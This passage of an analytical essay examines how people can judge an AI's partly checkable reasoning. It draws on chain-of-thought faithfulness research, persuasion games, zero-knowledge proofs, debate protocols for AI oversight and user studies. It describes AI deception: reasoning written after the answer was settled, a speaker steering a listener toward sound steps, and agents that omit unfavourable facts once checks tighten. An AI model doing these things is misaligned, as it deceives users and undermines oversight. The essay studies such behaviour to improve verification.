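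*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports good evidence on the other side, from an audit of 1,768 correct runs by a model also rewarded only for its final answers. Of the model's roughly 89,000 assertions, 94.6% were logically valid, and in 89.4% of the runs the answer followed from what the model had already established. A model trained directly on correct proofs did only modestly better, at 98.2% and 97.7%. Perhaps invalid steps are more common on problems where a model can get the answer without reasoning properly.

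Even with these good results, a spot check could miss errors. The runs averaged 50.5 assertions, so an error rate of 5.4% means nearly three invalid ones per run. If the errors are spread evenly, a reader who checks five assertions will find nothing wrong about three times in four. Most of the answers were still well supported, which means that many of the invalid assertions can't have been necessary. In a linked argument of the same length, where the conclusion depends on every step, the same error rate would usually leave the conclusion unsupported.

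### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

If a listener checks some steps and infers that the AI was careful about the others, they are assuming that the same process produced them all. If the AI wrote the steps to fit advice it had already settled on, their accuracy shows little about how well it chose that advice.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a model's written reasoning as necessary to its answer if changing the reasoning would change the answer. Reasoning that seems to lead perfectly to a conclusion can still fail this test, because the model may be answering directly from the question.

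Most of the evidence concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Finally, they had another AI judge, from the text alone, whether the model had reached an answer yet.

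On multiple-choice questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. The probes had a smaller advantage on harder science questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probes' rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, where zero means that they improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its written reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show. Changes of mind in the text appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, which suggests that they were real.

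The knee question could be of either type. If the AI has read a lot of guidance against the operation, it may recall the advice and then write six steps to support it. The advice might be reliable, but its reliability would come from the guidance, which the patient's three checks wouldn't test. If the AI had to work out the advice from the scan report and the trial, the checks would test part of the reasoning that led to it.

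Readers can't easily tell which steps in an AI's reasoning affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this in small models by restarting each one 50 times from every point in its working and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. A reader who checks only a few steps that look decisive may well choose ones that made no difference to the answer.

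A step that made no difference to the model can still be essential to the argument, so this research doesn't show which steps a listener may skip. The measurements also vary with the method used. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three automated methods judged the same 10,276 cases and gave rates of faithful reasoning that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The knee patient probably reads a finished explanation, not the working, so what the patient sees is even further from what the model did.

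### When the speaker steers the checks

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives a simple example in which, unlike the cases so far, the speaker may be trying to mislead the listener. Ten people will vote in an election, and a speaker who knows all their opinions reports that three of them support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, the listener can assume that the three are typical and that A will probably win. If the speaker wants the listener to believe A will win, whether or not that's true, the report is weak evidence, because the speaker could have found three supporters even if A were losing.

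The same trick works on the knee argument. In the six-step model, the patient's confidence rose from 0.574 to 0.790 after three successful checks, assuming the AI did not influence which steps the patient checked. Suppose instead that an AI with a flawed argument knows where the flaws are and can steer the patient to sound steps. It will nearly always have three to offer. A careful AI almost never writes six steps with fewer than three sound ones, and a careless AI does so only 1.7% of the time. Across sound and flawed arguments together, the three checks therefore succeed with probability 0.992. After they succeed, the chance that all six steps are sound is 0.574/0.992, or 0.58, almost the same as before the patient checked anything.

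If the patient thinks there is an even chance that the AI is steering, three successful checks raise that probability to about 0.67. An AI can also have this effect without intending to deceive, by taking more care over the parts it expects people to look up.

The listener can defend against this by choosing which steps to check after the AI has committed to the argument. This works for a statistician who could check any of the six steps, but not for the patient, because the AI can work out which three a layperson will be able to check.

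### When it helps to let the speaker choose

A listener sometimes does better by letting a self-interested speaker choose the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. The worker wants the job regardless.

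Suppose the two performances, x and y, are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer should hire if x + y is at least 1. On a square with x along one side and y up the other, the diagonal x + y = 1 separates the workers to hire from those to reject, and each group fills half of the square. The worker's own claims don't help, because every worker will claim to be good enough. An employer who checks nothing can only accept everyone or reject everyone, and is wrong half the time.

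Now suppose the employer always checks the first job and hires if x is at least 1/2. The employer wrongly hires workers with a high x but a y so low that the sum falls short. These workers fill a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8. The employer also wrongly rejects workers with a low x but a y high enough to make up for it, who fill another triangle of the same size. The chance of a mistake is therefore 1/8 + 1/8, or 1/4.

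Next, let the worker choose which job the employer checks, and require a performance of at least t, where t is 1/2 or more. The employer wrongly rejects workers whose performances are both below t but add up to at least 1. They fill a triangle with sides of 2t − 1. The employer wrongly hires workers who have one performance above t and another too low to bring the sum to 1, and they fill two triangles with sides of 1 − t. The total area is

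(2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)².

If t is 1/2, the chance of a mistake is still 1/4, so the employer gains nothing by letting the worker choose. The chance of a mistake is lowest when t is 2/3. All three triangles then have sides of 1/3 and an area of 1/18, for a total of 3/18, or 1/6, which agrees with the result in both papers. The employer benefits from the worker's choice only by setting a higher standard for the evidence the worker selects.

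Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no other rule does better, even one that uses chance. Suppose a worker deserves the job but has both performances below 2/3. Lowering either performance by 1/3 gives a worker who doesn't deserve the job but still matches the deserving worker on the other performance. Whichever performance the employer checks, one of these two undeserving workers could show the same result as the deserving one. So the employer must make at least one mistake, on average, among the three. Such sets of three, together with similar sets built around the other two triangles of mistakes, cover half of the square without overlapping. Since at least a third of the workers in that half are misjudged on average, the total error is at least 1/6.

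### Why this fails for a linked argument

Letting the worker choose which performance to show helps because one performance can make up for the other. Someone who can show 0.9 in one job needs only 0.1 in the other, so a very high performance is strong evidence for the total, even though the worker selected it. But in a linked argument, a sound step can't make up for a flawed one, however impressive the sound step looks.

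Suppose an argument needs both of its two steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of being sound. A listener who accepts the argument without checking is wrong 19% of the time. If the listener picks one step to check and accepts the argument when that step is sound, they are wrong only when the other step is flawed, which happens 9% of the time. If the speaker picks, a speaker with only one sound step will always show that one. The listener then rejects the argument only when both steps are flawed, which happens 1% of the time, and is still wrong 18% of the time.

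Glazer and Rubinstein's proof also covers this case. Three kinds of speaker matter: one with two sound steps, one with only the first step sound, and one with only the second step sound. Under any rule, the listener's chances of misjudging each of the three must add up to at least 1. If the listener always checks the first step, they add up to exactly 1, because the listener misjudges only the speaker whose second step is flawed. If the speaker chooses which step to show and the listener accepts any sound step, they add up to 2. The listener can't fix this by raising the standard, because a step can't be better than sound.

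When an AI's reasons are convergent, it is therefore worth asking for the best one. The listener can ask for it in a form they can check, and hold it to a high standard. The knee argument is mostly linked, so the patient would learn more by choosing which step to check, but they can't check the steps that matter.

Sometimes a listener can limit the speaker's choice without choosing the evidence. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker's position or not. The listener should agree if at least three do, but the speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong whenever exactly two of the five support the speaker, which happens 10 times in 32. If the listener accepts only two supporting facts that are next to each other in a fixed order unrelated to the subject, the error rate halves to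 5 in 32. This rule works because a speaker with only two supporting facts usually doesn't have an adjacent pair, while a speaker with three or more nearly always does.

### How people play the game

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a version of the two-fact game on 192 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver should accept if the cards added up to at least 11, but could see only one. In half the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender did.

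Senders who could choose which card to reveal showed the higher one 96% of the time. When they had a losing hand that included a card of 7 or more, 79% of the time they told the truth about the high card and exaggerated the low one enough to make the hand look good. The receiver then saw a true, checked statement next to a false, unchecked one. When senders claimed a good hand, receivers caught a false statement less than 4% of the time if the sender chose the card, and 30% of the time if the receiver chose it.

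Yet receivers decided correctly about equally often in both versions, 76.7% of the time when the sender chose and 78.2% when the receiver did. That fits the theory, in which a receiver who plays well loses nothing by letting the sender choose. But these receivers didn't play especially well. When the sender chose and showed a truthfully reported 6, they accepted more than 40% of the time, although rejecting would have been the better choice. If they had accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and showed a 7 or higher, they would have been right 82.2% of the time, over 99% of the best possible result against these senders.

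The cards are convergent evidence, because a 9 makes up for a 2. An experiment in which both cards had to be good would be closer to the knee argument. The theory predicts that receivers would then lose a lot by letting the sender choose.

### AI agents under partial verification

Making checks easier can leave listeners worse informed, because a speaker may respond by telling them less. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, model a speaker who must make an effort to provide information and listeners who can then make an effort to discover the truth for themselves. When checking becomes easier, more listeners check, and the speaker may rely on them to do so. Under some conditions the speaker stops providing information altogether and the extra checks don't make up for the loss, so listeners of every type are worse informed on average than when checking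 was harder. This is a theoretical possibility, not a forecast, but it means that counting checks isn't enough to show whether listeners are better off.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, observed a similar move towards silence in AI agents. One model described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another had to work out the facts with a limited number of checks. Only half of the facts were verifiable. When the researchers removed all checks for one pair of models, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When they instead let the receiver see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones. Verifying every statement may therefore lead a dishonest speaker to omit facts instead, and omissions are harder to check.

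Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that models that are better at persuading tend to be worse at checking. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one of the two best senders and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver and a poor sender. But they tested only five models, and GPT-4.1-mini was the worst in both roles. The safer conclusion is that an AI that argues well isn't necessarily good at checking someone else's argument.

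Random checks can also deter lying if speakers expect a penalty when caught. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one copy of GPT-4.1 act as a trader, proposing deals with up to four checkable claims, and another act as a risk manager, sometimes auditing those claims. Suppose the trader gains V from a successful lie and loses L if the lie is detected. Ignoring the small amount the trader loses by writing the claims, it can expect no gain from lying once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, that chance has to be at least one in three.

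The researchers found that checking one random claim per audit did about as well as checking all four. With one check, 0.6% of approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% for full audits. They attribute this to deterrence, but their results make that doubtful. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, which by their formula was too few to make lying unprofitable in the main version of the game. Bad approvals were also below 1% without any audits, so there was little misconduct to deter. The borderline proposals they focused on all complied with the rules by design.

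Their audits did show the weakness of a small sample. Full audits found a problem 26% of the time, while audits of a single claim never did. A random check of one claim in four should have found at least a quarter of the false claims, so perhaps the auditor could find some of the problems only by comparing several claims. Deterrence also requires a penalty, and the knee patient, alone in a chat with an AI, has no obvious way to impose one.

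## Procedures that make a small check enough

A few random checks of an ordinary argument will usually miss a single fatal flaw. For some kinds of claim, though, computer scientists have designed procedures in which a small check catches almost any falsehood. In these procedures, a checker who can do only a little work faces a prover who is far more capable and may be lying.

A weak checker can most easily handle claims that are hard to establish but easy to confirm. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich 2025) gives the example of a claim that 100 equations in 100 unknowns have a whole-number solution. Finding a solution may be hopeless, but anyone can test one by putting the numbers into the equations. Some AI discoveries can be checked in a similar way. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, anyone who doubts a full attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme,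 can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys.

Other claims have no known short proof of this kind. Suppose the prover says that two systems of equations are different, meaning that renaming the unknowns and reordering the equations can't turn one into the other. The checker can toss a coin to choose one of the systems, secretly rename and reorder it, and ask the prover which one it was. If the systems differ, a capable enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row.

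Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, but even the cleverest prover has only a small, known chance of convincing the checker of a false one. The checker has to choose its questions at random, because a prover who could predict them could prepare for them.

### Hidden colours on a map

Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Four colours are enough for any map, but three are enough only for some, and a three-colouring of a large map can be very hard to find. The prover wants to convince the checker without revealing the colouring. They repeat the following round many times:

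1. The prover shuffles the three colours, so that all the red regions might become blue and all the blue ones green, and puts each region's colour in a sealed envelope.
2. The checker picks one border at random.
3. The prover opens the envelopes on either side of it. If the colours match, the checker rejects the claim.
4. The prover takes back the other envelopes unopened.

If the map has no three-colouring, at least one border will have the same colour on both sides, however the prover fills the envelopes. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a 1% chance of picking such a border in each round. The chance that a cheating prover passes 1,000 rounds is therefore at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000.

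The checker learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours, and the shuffle makes every such pair equally likely. The checker could have produced the same kind of sequence by rolling a die. Without the shuffle, they could work out the whole colouring, border by border. A proof that reveals only that the claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

The procedure works because the prover has to commit to the colours before the check. A prover who could fill the envelopes after hearing which border the checker wanted would always show two different colours. The checker must also choose at random, or the prover could put the bad border where the checker won't look. Finally, the flaw has to be visible in a single check, as it is here because a bad colouring always has at least one border with the same colour on both sides. The knee argument meets only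 the first of these conditions, since the AI can predict the patient's checks and checking any single step wouldn't reveal an omitted trial.

On a computer, the prover replaces the envelopes with coded messages that the checker can't read and the prover can't later change. This depends on the assumption, which underlies most modern cryptography, that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse.

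The procedure doesn't save the checker any work. Opening every envelope once would settle the question after checking 100 borders instead of running 1,000 rounds, but it would also reveal the colouring.

### Proofs that spread their errors

A probabilistically checkable proof lets a checker judge the whole proof by reading a tiny, randomly chosen part of it. The prover first rewrites an ordinary proof in a longer, redundant form. A single bad line can invalidate an ordinary proof and be easy to miss, but in the new form any purported proof of a false claim has errors throughout.

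Goldreich considers the full construction too complex for a popular account, but one of its ingredients is fairly simple. Any list of 100 numbers determines exactly one curve of a certain kind, a polynomial with powers up to x⁹⁹, that passes through all of them in order. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than 99 points. So suppose the prover writes down the curve's value at a million points instead of just the original 100. Changing one number on the list now changes at least 999,901 of the million values, and someone who compares the two versions at one random point has a better than 99.99% chance of noticing. (A cheating prover might write down values that don't lie on any such curve, so the full construction also has to test for that.)

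With the complete method, the checker can read as few as three bits, however long the proof is. Goldreich explains that a correct proof always passes and a false one fails with a probability of at least 0.49. Reading a few more bits raises this to at least one half. A false proof then has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty independent runs of this longer check.

### Why an ordinary argument can't be rewritten this way

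Goldreich's methods apply to self-contained claims. A system of equations, for example, includes everything that determines whether it has a solution. But the knee argument doesn't include the scan, the researchers' records or the facts that would show whether the trial's patients resembled this patient. Someone could formalize the argument and prove that its conclusion follows from its premises, but that wouldn't show whether the premises are true.

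Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe the obstacle more exactly in *How to Avoid Debate*. They treat human judgement, or a database such as the web, as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see. The classical methods need a full mathematical description of every step, and nobody has such a description of how a surgeon decides that two patients are alike. The paper cites a proof that no interactive proof system can handle every computation that uses an oracle. Intuitively, if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

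Random checks work better when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would survive a small share of wrong answers. Suppose an argument rests on 1,000 human judgements, and its conclusion would stay the same even if 5% of them were wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 50 of the judgements must be wrong, and 60 random checks have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If one wrong judgement could overturn the conclusion, the same 60 checks would have only a 6% chance of finding it. In both cases, the prover has to commit to the answers before the checks are chosen.

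Chen and colleagues suggest making an argument more robust by putting each question to several people, or asking it in several ways, and taking the majority answer. That helps only if people make different mistakes, and surgeons who learned from the same textbooks may make the same ones.

### Whether this is a third kind of ground

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker accept a claim without trusting the prover, since even a known liar would have to pass the same rounds. But the checker learns nothing about why the claim is true, so accepting it is not clearly a case of either believing for reasons or trusting the speaker.

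Goldreich explains the second point by imagining a completely trustworthy oracle that tells the checker the claim is true. A proof counts as zero-knowledge only if the checker can work out nothing more from it than from the oracle's word. Such a proof therefore gives the checker what bare testimony from an infallible speaker would, without needing such a speaker.

A zero-knowledge proof looks more like ordinary evidence than a third kind of ground. The checker has watched 1,000 rounds succeed, which is more than 20,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A thermometer likewise gives a parent evidence that a child has a fever without explaining the fever. The puzzle arises because "reasons" can mean either evidence that a claim is true or an explanation of why it is true. Most arguments provide some of both, while a zero-knowledge proof provides only evidence.

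It also resembles Goldman's indirect justification, which rests on watching an expert perform. The checker infers that the prover has a colouring, which means that one exists. A fluent debater can fake expertise, but a prover without a colouring would need extraordinary luck to pass every round.

The evidence is good only for the person who chose the borders. A recording of all 1,000 rounds shouldn't convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the borders beforehand. Easwaran objected to a published list of successful primality tests for much the same reason.

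A checker who uses a computer must still trust the cryptography, the software and the experts who say the method works, though not the prover. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how outsiders exploited software bugs, since patched, to produce a valid-looking proof of a result they didn't have.

Such a proof may also establish less than the listener wants to know. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a way for a company to commit to a particular AI model and then prove that each reply came from it. The knee patient would then know which model's track record to look up, but not whether the advice was good. The method also still has a high overhead, 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

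### Two AIs and one judge

Debate is an attempt to make small checks work for questions that depend on human judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. One AI makes a claim and breaks it into parts. A second AI attacks the part it considers false, and the first defends that part by breaking it down further. They continue until the disputed part is small enough for a person to judge.

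For example, a second AI might challenge the claim that the trial's patients resembled the knee patient. It could object that the trial excluded people whose knee had recently locked, and that this patient's knee locked last week. Debate has then turned a claim that only experts could assess into two that the patient can check, although surgeons could still disagree about whether the locking matters.

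The judge in a debate may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation in which one debater writes out every step and the other gives the number of a wrong step. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits for that number and three more for the step's result and its two inputs. But the paper assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find the mistake.

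### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters can't always find the flaw in an argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (2020), reported experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as far as they could tell, it affected every physics question they were studying.

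They give a recipe for building such an argument. Let F be a false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle, then asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two assertions imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. If A is true, the second assertion is false. Neither debater knows which one is false. The dishonest debater can split each assertion in the same way, and after ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 parts, exactly one of which is false.

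The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails. For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. To keep identifying the false claim as the ranges got smaller, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which nobody is known to have done.

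Judges can't solve the problem by rejecting all long arguments in which every part matters, since many honest arguments are like that too. Any part the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, but it will almost always be right in an obfuscated argument as well. Barnes and Christiano had already introduced a rule that stopped debaters from changing what they meant halfway through, but this doesn't help when a dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, because that debater has no need to change their meaning.

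They also think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can show this with an argument a layperson can verify at every step. An honest AI, like the surgeon who senses that a knee won't improve, might sometimes have excellent advice but no fully checkable argument to give the patient.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes making debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but somebody has to produce the whole argument, however long it is.

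### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a revision of a 2025 paper, give the critic an easier job. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
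2. The prover breaks its claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, both separately and in combination. It might say that each of ten parts is 90% likely to be true, but that exactly one of them is false.
4. The prover chooses a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that part, until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

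The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong. The early rounds test the estimator's consistency by comparing its probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the parts. The last round compares its probability with the human's judgement. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover that loses points to a lying estimator early can win back more when the lie is exposed.

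Suppose the prover has obfuscated its argument, and neither side knows which of the ten parts is false. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that the estimate is too low, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1. One time in ten, it has picked the false part and loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing, so a prover that can't find the flaw can't gain from the argument. Under the old rules, the critic lost if it couldn't find the flaw.

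The main theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum average score against any estimator, provided that the prover can answer every part correctly and its argument is stable. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can keep its average score close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each claim has few parts, but the computing power required grows about eightfold with each additional part. So if training leads the prover and the estimator to play well enough, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

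An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a linked argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

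Under these rules, a prover that is right can still lose if the only arguments it can find are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any one of them. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the construction in the proof uses the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

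The theorem illustrates how easily a flaw can escape notice. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, so the proof of the main theorem failed. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error.

### A later protocol, and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case the prover loses immediately, or picks one part at random for further debate. The critic doesn't need to know which parts are false.

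Suppose a prover says that two thirds of the papers on some question support its claim, when in fact at most half do. The prover must then have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers it lists as support, so a critic who checks one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. The new rules don't allow the prover to argue instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, since a single mistake could overturn that majority and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

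The saving grows as the debate goes deeper. If each claim splits into 99 parts and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument has 970,299 parts at the bottom. If the chance of picking a false part is at least one in four at every level, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and the chance that none of 300 independent debates exposes it is less than 1%.

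This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do substantially better on these problems. An argument that depends on each of a very large number of human judgements will therefore still take a lot of human work to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

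All these protocols reduce the number of checks, but the knee patient's difficulty is that some of the six steps are beyond their competence. The theorems assume that the judge gets the final question right. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, judges hired online did so badly that the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Even at the final questions, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the right answer to favour the honest debater.

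## What people do when they can check only part of an AI's reasoning

The earlier examples used an invented reader who judges steps by how plausible they sound. Experimenters have tested real people by showing them right and wrong answers from an AI, with or without its reasoning, and asking which ones to accept. Discrimination, one way to summarise the results, is the rate at which people accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, someone who guesses scores zero on average, and a perfect judge scores 100 points.

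### Exam problems that were too hard for the readers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in roughly the knee patient's position. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the Indian Institutes of Technology entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow a solution but not to find one. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

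Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning the model had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning, a short argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

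| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who read the AI's full reasoning accepted 15 points more of the right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. If the reasoning had merely persuaded them, both rates should have risen. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The results for one-sided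 explanations fit that conclusion a little better, since acceptance rose by 4 points for wrong answers, though it rose by 14 for right ones.

Palod and colleagues also say that showing arguments for and against an answer was the only format that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did both too, by smaller margins. The answer-only group did worst on the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Its rate was 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for readers of the full reasoning. The researchers suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the reasoning gave the other groups information that the answer-only group lacked.

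The experiment is too small to show whether the full reasoning helped a lot or not at all. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The full reasoning improved discrimination by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points in each direction. That margin assumes every judgement was independent, but each person made eight of them and half of the problems were the same for everyone, so the true margin is probably wider.

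Even taken at face value, the gain from seeing the full reasoning is modest. Readers who saw it were 1.39 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so if an answer has an even chance of being right, their acceptance raises that chance to 58%. Acceptance by the answer-only group raises it to 53%. These figures are not far from the invented reader's, whose approval of a step raised an even chance to 54%.

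### A stricter reader or a better one

People told right answers from wrong ones equally well whether they saw the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments. Those who saw both sides accepted about 7 points fewer of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones, so they seem to have become stricter.

An example from the paper suggests why. The AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes somebody could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Such warnings apply to almost any solution, so they may make a reader more cautious, but they don't show where an error is.

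Whether more caution helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong half the time, so the stricter readers gave up about one right answer for each wrong one they avoided. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same change would make them give up about nine right answers for each wrong one they avoided.

After each problem, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83% of responses), even though a different model had written them. They said yes in 56.5% of responses to the full reasoning.

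The paper's percentages are detailed enough to work out the counts for the full reasoning. When participants found it helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, a difference of 4 percentage points. When they didn't, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. So participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost only when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Because they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, some may have called it unhelpful only because they had already rejected the answer. Even so, on these figures, a reader who feels that an AI's explanation has made everything clear has little reason to be surer that the answer is right.

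### Readers who could solve the problem themselves

Some of Palod and colleagues' participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately. Of these, people in the answer-only group judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those who also read the full reasoning. People who said they couldn't solve the problem did better with the reasoning (59% correct) than with the answer alone (47%). These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who can work out the answer has less to gain from an explanation.

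Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested 19 relatively capable university students, who had passed a screening test that required them to spot mistakes in AI solutions. Each student judged 16 answers to school competition problems, half with the AI's justification and half without. They had no scratch paper and at most four minutes per problem. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

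Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that justifications can hurt. But 19 students each made eight judgements of each kind, or 152 per kind, so the two figures differ by only four judgements. It is safer to conclude that the justifications made little difference to people who could already do most of the work in their heads.

The researchers gave the same 40 problems to three small language models. When the models saw only the AI's answer and had to respond immediately, they were right 55% of the time. With the justification, they were right 85% of the time, and they did equally well without it if they could reason for themselves first. The increase was this large partly because the researchers had picked problems that models would often get wrong when judging quickly. Still, the justification seems to have replaced reasoning that the models could have done themselves.

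The knee patient is in a worse position than these students, who could have checked a doubtful step in an algebra problem themselves.

### A measure of how well explanations expose mistakes

Raw accuracy is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything without reading a word is also right 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call error verifiability. They sort answers by whether they are right and by whether the reader would have judged them correctly without the explanation. Then they average how often the reader judges correctly with the explanation in each of the four groups:

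v = (a + b + c + d) / 4

- a: wrong answers that the reader would have accepted
- b: wrong answers that the reader would have rejected
- c: right answers that the reader would have rejected
- d: right answers that the reader would have accepted

A reader who accepts everything gets groups a and b wrong and groups c and d right, for a score of 0.5. A reader who ignores the explanation and keeps their original judgement also scores 0.5, getting a and c wrong and b and d right. Readers score higher only if explanations correct their mistaken judgements at a higher rate than they spoil their correct ones.

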